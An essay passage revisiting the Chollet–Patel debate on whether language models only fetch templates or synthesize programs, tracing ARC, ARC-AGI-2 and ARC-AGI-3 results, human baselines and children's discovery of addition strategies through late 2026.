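Chollet placed systems on a spectrum from fetching to synthesis. At one end is a system that has a huge store of pieces and combines them only in shallow ways. He put language models at this end, including one that Jack Cole, a competitor in the ARC contest, had trained on millions of generated puzzles and then trained briefly on each test puzzle. At the other end is a program that has 100 to 200 basic operations, such as rotating a shape, and searches through long combinations of them. "They are the same thing, just different ends of the spectrum," Chollet said. He expected the best systems to lie in between.

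As an illustration, suppose that one system has 200 operations and tries chains of five, while another has a million pieces and joins them in pairs:

- 200⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹¹ programs
- 1,000,000² = 10¹² programs

The second number is about three times the first, but the larger store can't produce every program the deeper search can. Take a puzzle that requires five steps: find the largest shape, cut it out, rotate it, recolour it and repeat it across the grid. The system that joins pairs can solve this only if its store contains pieces that do several of these steps at once. There are 40,000 possible two-step pieces and 8 million three-step ones. Even if the store contained all the two-step pieces and filled the remaining 960,000 places with three-step ones, the system could make at most 7.7 × 10¹⁰ of the five-step programs, less than a quarter of them. But some of its pieces may do things that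 no short chain of the 200 operations can, such as recognizing a roughly drawn face.

Deep search is also slow. At a million programs a second, trying all 3.2 × 10¹¹ would take almost four days. If something could narrow the choice at each step to the ten most promising operations, only 100,000 programs would remain, and trying them all would take a tenth of a second. This is why Chollet wanted a neural network to guide the search, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick which moves to consider.

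Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), measured how far search can go without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that account for a puzzle's examples, guided by description length. It improves its candidates through evolutionary search and hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. That score is now low, since the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25% on the private puzzles, according to Faisal in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

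Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the system that had won the 2025 contest. NVIDIA says the NVARC team did the complex reasoning in advance, when generating a large collection of practice puzzles, so that the final models only had to recognize patterns and adapt them. NVARC alone had scored about 24%, according to ARC Prize, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The gain suggests that AlexNot solved some puzzles NVARC could not, so the two ends of Chollet's spectrum apparently reach different programs in practice as well as in arithmetic.

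AlexNot's own 13.33% doesn't belong in the same comparison because it comes from the public puzzles. Imbue (2026), an AI company that has also tested a system on those puzzles, warns that such scores are not fully comparable with scores on the leaderboard's hidden puzzles. People supplied AlexNot's detectors, so by Chollet's reasoning its programmers deserve some of the credit for its success.

### Translating from a grammar book

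Patel's main example of a model learning something new was Google's translation test of Gemini 1.5. Google put a grammar book and a dictionary for Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, into the prompt, and Gemini could then translate into the language. Patel said that he couldn't have learned to form Spanish sentences from a dictionary, but the comparison is uneven because Gemini also had a grammar book. Google more fairly compared Gemini with a person who had learned from the same materials, and reported that the two translated from English into Kalamang at a similar level.

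Chollet first replied that a model able to learn like this should also do well on ARC puzzles, which are much simpler. When Patel pressed him, he said he assumed the model had "mined the required template" from its vast training data and was reusing it.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) later tested the parts of the book separately. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from its example sentences, printed with their translations, rather than its explanations of the grammar. This weakens the claim that the model studies a language's rules and applies them. The model may still have learned something from the examples, since people learn a great deal of language that way too.

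Chollet's reply is probably untestable as he stated it. He didn't say what the template was or which tasks it would fail on, so he could explain any success in the same way. The reply also can't account for everything the model used. Gemini might have already had a general procedure for translation, such as finding a similar sentence and replacing the words, but if its training data contained practically no Kalamang, it must have taken the words from the prompt.

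A more specific version could be tested with two invented languages whose descriptions are equally short. One would have grammar like that of known languages, and the other would have rules that no human language uses, such as marking the past tense on every third word. If a model relies on templates for human languages, it should do much worse on the second. People might also do worse on it, so the experiment would need a human group for comparison.

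### People and a network learning the same language

Lake and Baroni (2023) ran a comparison of this kind in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, though with only one sort of made-up language. Some of its words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means to repeat something three times, then "dax fep" means three red circles. People saw a few instructions with the correct circles and then had to interpret new combinations.

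They got about four in five right, and so did a small neural network that Lake and Baroni had trained for the purpose. The network's weights didn't change during the test, so it had to work out the meanings from the examples in its prompt. This is good evidence against the view that neural networks can only reuse combinations they have seen. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, which is less impressive because its training had included human-like mistakes.

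The network had practised on a long series of similar languages in which the words kept changing meaning. The people had not, although they had spent their lives using language and following instructions. On a separate test, the network failed completely when a command required a longer output than any it had practised. Like the model that could continue lines and waves but not their sum, it had learned to make new combinations of a familiar kind. Patel can reply that the remedy is more varied practice, but Chollet would answer that somebody has to know in advance which kinds to practise.

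### Learning that does not last

Chollet complained to Patel that a model in ordinary use is frozen and isn't "learning anything on the fly." That is true by definition if learning requires a change in the weights. But a model that can translate Kalamang only with the book in its prompt has adapted in some sense, and so has a network that infers what "dax" means. These adaptations don't last. Without the book in its prompt, the model can no longer translate Kalamang, whereas a person who has worked through the grammar keeps at least some of it and can build on it later.

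In 2024 Patel mentioned this mainly as a problem that his more optimistic friends expected to solve soon. They thought a model could talk through what it had read and then train on the result, which would move the knowledge from the prompt into the weights. By 2025 he saw the lack of such continual learning as a major obstacle to humanlike work. He wrote that models could become quite useful during a session but lost what they had learned about his preferences when it ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

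Rereading a long file of notes at the start of each session helps a model, but the notes preserve only what somebody thought to write down, and the model has to interpret them afresh every time. A programmer who works out how to stop a shop from charging its customers twice adds the method to their own store and uses it in later solutions, while a model with fixed weights may have to work out the same fix again in its next session.

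## Working out a method for an unfamiliar task

Patel and Chollet both described addition as something children learn from a teacher. Most children do learn their first method that way, but many then find a better one by themselves.

### An addition method nobody taught

Schools teach young children to add by counting everything. To solve 2 + 5, a child raises two fingers while counting to 2, raises five more while counting to 5, and then counts all the raised fingers from 1 to 7. That makes 14 counts. Older children say "5" and count on, "6, 7", which takes two counts.

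To see how this change happens, Siegler and Jenkins (1989) gave each of eight children about 15 addition problems a week for 11 weeks and asked after each problem how the child had got the answer. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) reports that, as far as the experimenters could tell, the children's schools taught only the longer method during this time. Even so, seven of the eight children began counting on from the larger number, and the videotapes show that the experimenter gave them no help.

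The children first used the new method on ordinary problems such as 2 + 5 and 3 + 1. They weren't stuck, and some had already solved the same problem the old way. The children received a gold star for each correct answer, whichever method they used, so the reward alone can't explain the change. Some didn't notice that they had switched methods. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler describes children who said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

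In that account, written while the study was still running, Siegler thought that problems like 24 + 3 strongly encouraged children to discover the method. Jones and VanLehn instead say that such problems led children who already knew the method to use it more, but didn't lead the others to discover it.

All eight children also used a halfway method, in which they counted "1, 2" on one hand and continued from 3 to 7 on the other. Jones and VanLehn wrote a computer program that goes through similar stages, starting with the taught method and dropping steps that turn out to be unnecessary. The program needed some help: Jones and VanLehn made it fail now and then when it counted the larger number second, to imitate a confusion they thought children experienced.

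If children do something similar, a new method can come from small edits to a stored one. This still fits Chollet's definition of program synthesis, because the children already had the pieces and worked out how to combine them without being shown. But they hardly did it "on the fly", since they had 15 problems a week for eleven weeks, or 165 in total, and Siegler reports that some children made the discovery only after 25 or more sessions.

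Children can also recognize a good method before they use it. In *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains* (1994), five-year-olds who did not yet add by counting on from the larger number judged that method smarter than an invalid one that was equally unfamiliar. Such judgement could save them much trial and error.

AM 590 The Answer's *Children can be systematic problem-solvers at younger ages than psychologists had thought* describes another example, a game in which 123 children aged 4 to 10 had to put creatures in order of height without seeing how tall they were. Clicking on two creatures swapped them only if they were in the wrong order. The children discovered at least two sorting methods that computer scientists study, including selection sort, which settles one place in the line at a time.

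### How people do on ARC

An ARC puzzle shows about three examples, from which the solver must work out a new rule within minutes. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%, that any smart person should get 90 to 95%, and that a five-year-old could get more than half right. Patel doubted that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website offering small paid tasks, were typical of people in general. He also wanted someone to repeat the experiment, since results from small samples often fail to replicate.

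He was right to ask. In an earlier study, probably the source of Chollet's figure, people solved 83.8% of the puzzles, but the study used only 40, all from the easier public set. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people across all 800 public puzzles, giving most of them five each. With three attempts at each puzzle, people solved 76.2% of the training set and 64.2% of the harder evaluation set. On the first attempt, they solved 59.9% and 47.8%.

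These people also came from Mechanical Turk, so the study addresses Patel's doubt about the size of the sample but not about who was in it. About a quarter of those given evaluation puzzles did not finish. LeGris and colleagues estimated the average score on that set at between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the missing attempts would have gone.

The results support Patel's remark that people vary widely. A third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and one in six solved none. Some of those who solved none may have been in a hurry, so their scores don't show that they couldn't solve the puzzles.

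Organizers often describe the later tests as 100% solvable by people, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, out of the two to ten who tried it. If ten people each have a 64% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is over 99.9%. So a group can solve every puzzle even if its average member fails more than a third of them.

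There are fewer human scores on the hidden puzzles. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that these two were probably not typical. A model's 70% on hidden puzzles therefore can't be judged better or worse than the 64.2% that people scored on public ones.

### What would have changed Chollet's mind

Chollet told Patel he would need evidence from a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks truly new relative to its training data. When Patel asked whether a model that solved 80% of ARC within a year would put us on track for AGI, Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes," but he doubted that a model would reach that score so soon.

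He also attached a condition, which he revised as they talked. At first he wanted a model trained only on core knowledge, then he said that its training must not explicitly try to anticipate the test. He would allow some fine-tuning on ARC-like material and a tool for running code, but not tens of millions of generated puzzles. The boundary is blurry because ARC's public training puzzles are meant to teach the format and the core knowledge, so practising on them seems fair, but they are also the best available guide to the hidden puzzles.

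Jack Cole's entry, with 35% one of the best at the time, broke this condition because its model had practised on millions of generated puzzles. But Chollet was impressed by what it did next. The model was small, with 240 million parameters, and if its weights stayed fixed during the test, it got only 1 or 2%. Nearly all of its success depended on test-time fine-tuning, which works like this:

1. Take a copy of the trained model.
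2. Train the copy briefly on the test puzzle's own example pairs. Developers can make more examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours.
3. Have the copy produce the missing grid.
4. Start again with a fresh copy for the next puzzle.

Suppose the rule is that a red shape slides over to touch a blue one. The original model may already be able to pick out shapes, move them and detect contact. The brief training strengthens the combination of these abilities that reproduces the examples. Chollet called this "effectively a form of program synthesis", since it assembles known pieces into a solution for one task. The resulting program consists of adjusted weights instead of lines of code.

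Fine-tuning is one kind of test-time adaptation, extra computation or training on the task at hand after ordinary training has ended. Another kind, which soon proved far more successful, leaves the weights unchanged and has the model write a long chain of thought before it answers.

### From o3 to ARC-AGI-2

In December 2024, six months after the interview, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the score had risen from 0% to only 5%.

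In the announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet described o3 as "deep learning-guided program search". He thought the programs were chains of thought in ordinary language and that the underlying language model guided which ones were tried. This was his interpretation, not OpenAI's account of its model. He thought this search explained why running o3 on a single puzzle could cost thousands of dollars. LeGris and colleagues had paid people $10 for about five puzzles.

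o3 therefore passed 80% in half the time Patel had suggested. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, which Chollet's condition seems to allow. He did change his mind to some extent, and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. With Knoop and colleagues, he later said that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", where fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

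ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in March 2025, had more complex puzzles, and scores dropped. That year's contest winner, NVARC, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents. Gemini scored 54% at $31 a puzzle when it ran with software from the company Poetiq that made it repeatedly check and revise its solutions.

A year later the contest entries were far ahead of that. According to Faisal, four passed 85%, the grand prize target, and Yi-Chia Chen's came first. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a compute budget of $50 for 120 puzzles in these contests, or about 42 cents each. The objection that machines solve such puzzles only at absurd expense is now much weaker. But Chollet's 2019 formula measures efficiency by prior knowledge and experience, and a system that is very cheap to run may have needed an enormous amount of practice.

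### Games without instructions

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, are small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying moves. Leading models did badly for the first few months. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the trouble to the way the test was run. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and condense a long history. With these two settings on, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

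ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. In the standard one, only the notes a model saves carry over from one request to the next. In the other, its earlier reasoning carries over too.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
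| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The September scores come from ARC Prize and the December ones from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra's two scores are for different levels of reasoning effort, but at the highest level the gap was almost as large, 62.7% against 98.6%. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. The other setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players can remember their earlier moves and don't have to rely only on notes.

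ARC Prize also measures action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a model takes to finish a level with the number people take. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

This measure comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a plain score does. Every move in an unfamiliar game gives the player experience, so a player who needs few moves has learned the rules from little evidence. But the measure ignores what the model learned in training and how long it thinks between moves, so a model could consider thousands of possibilities before making one move. More thinking even made the test cheaper for GPT-6 Astra, because it wasted fewer moves. In the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000, and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000.

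GPT-6 Astra's notes are perhaps the best evidence of synthesis. It wrote down how a game worked as logical rules and made up a shorthand for tracking the game and planning ahead. To take an invented example, it might note that a key opens only doors of its own colour, then use a letter for each key and door to plan a route. In the program searches Chollet described to Patel, people write the basic operations in advance, whereas GPT-6 Astra devised its own language as it played. In the standard setup it carried forward only its notes, so it must have relied on them.

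### Could practice explain the scores?

Developers can prepare for these tests. OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, and a company can build as many practice games as it likes. Chollet and colleagues warned in January 2026 that leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject, and that this had created new forms of contamination. Practice can help even if no hidden puzzle leaks, because a model that has studied hundreds of public puzzles may know what kinds of rules the designers tend to use and try those first.

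A correct answer also doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. If the largest shape in every example happens to be red, "recolour the largest shape" and "recolour the red shape" give the same grids. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticizes most AI studies for assuming that accuracy is a good stand-in for competence.

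But practice can't be the whole explanation. Cole's model had practised on millions of puzzles and still solved almost none until it could adapt. A system called CompressARC adapts without any earlier practice. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description of it. With just 76,000 parameters, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. It solved only 4% of ARC-AGI-2, so knowledge or practice probably matters more as the puzzles get harder.

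For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorize them. Testing the leading companies' models still requires sending games through those companies' systems, which carries some risk of a leak. The contest entries run offline, and the best, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Practice on other games may well teach a system how to explore and test its guesses, but it doesn't teach it the rules of a game it has never seen. People who have played a lot of video games presumably have a similar advantage.

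### Whose prediction held up

In 2024 Patel's more optimistic friends already agreed that scaling was not enough. They expected developers to add reinforcement learning to a large language model, rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They thought this was fairly straightforward and would happen within a couple of years. Chollet replied, "It is everything," and called it the hard and unobvious part rather than a technical detail.

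The friends were clearly right about the timing, and they were right that the improvement could be built on top of language models, which Chollet had called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He had expected the best systems to be explicit program searches that used neural networks for suggestions. In o3 and its successors, the language model writes the chain of thought, so if this is a search, the model performs it.

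Chollet was right that something was missing, because four years of larger models had barely raised the ARC score. He had named adaptation at test time as the missing part before o3 appeared, so he can fairly claim the later successes as support for his view.

The results don't support Chollet's view that language models can only fetch memorized templates. In the interview, Patel suggested that a model's middle layers might be doing a kind of program search. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet said, but he added that models able to synthesize even simple new programs should be able to solve ARC. Models built on the same foundations now solve it. If he replied that they no longer count as language models because they synthesize programs, his original claim could never be proven wrong.

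By January 2026 Chollet was drawing a different contrast. He and his colleagues wrote that AI could reliably automate a field if its training covered the subject and there was a way to check the answers, but that AI reasoning remained tied to what a model knows, whereas human reasoning "is not similarly bound to knowledge." The claim about humans seems too strong. Chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are in random positions, and Siegler notes that young children find it much harder to start counting from an arbitrary number than from one. A child who can't do that yet can't use the better way of adding.

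The same report described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "firmly within the realm of science fiction." It came out before GPT-6 Astra, and before Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team was saying by December that AI could exhaustively work through open problems once somebody had formalized them. The team is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

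That would be a harder standard than the one Chollet set in 2024, when he asked for simple new programs built from known pieces, and harder than anything the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study did. Patel had already objected in the interview that most people can't come up with new theorems either, so the new test will need scores from ordinary people, not only from a panel whose members can together solve every task.
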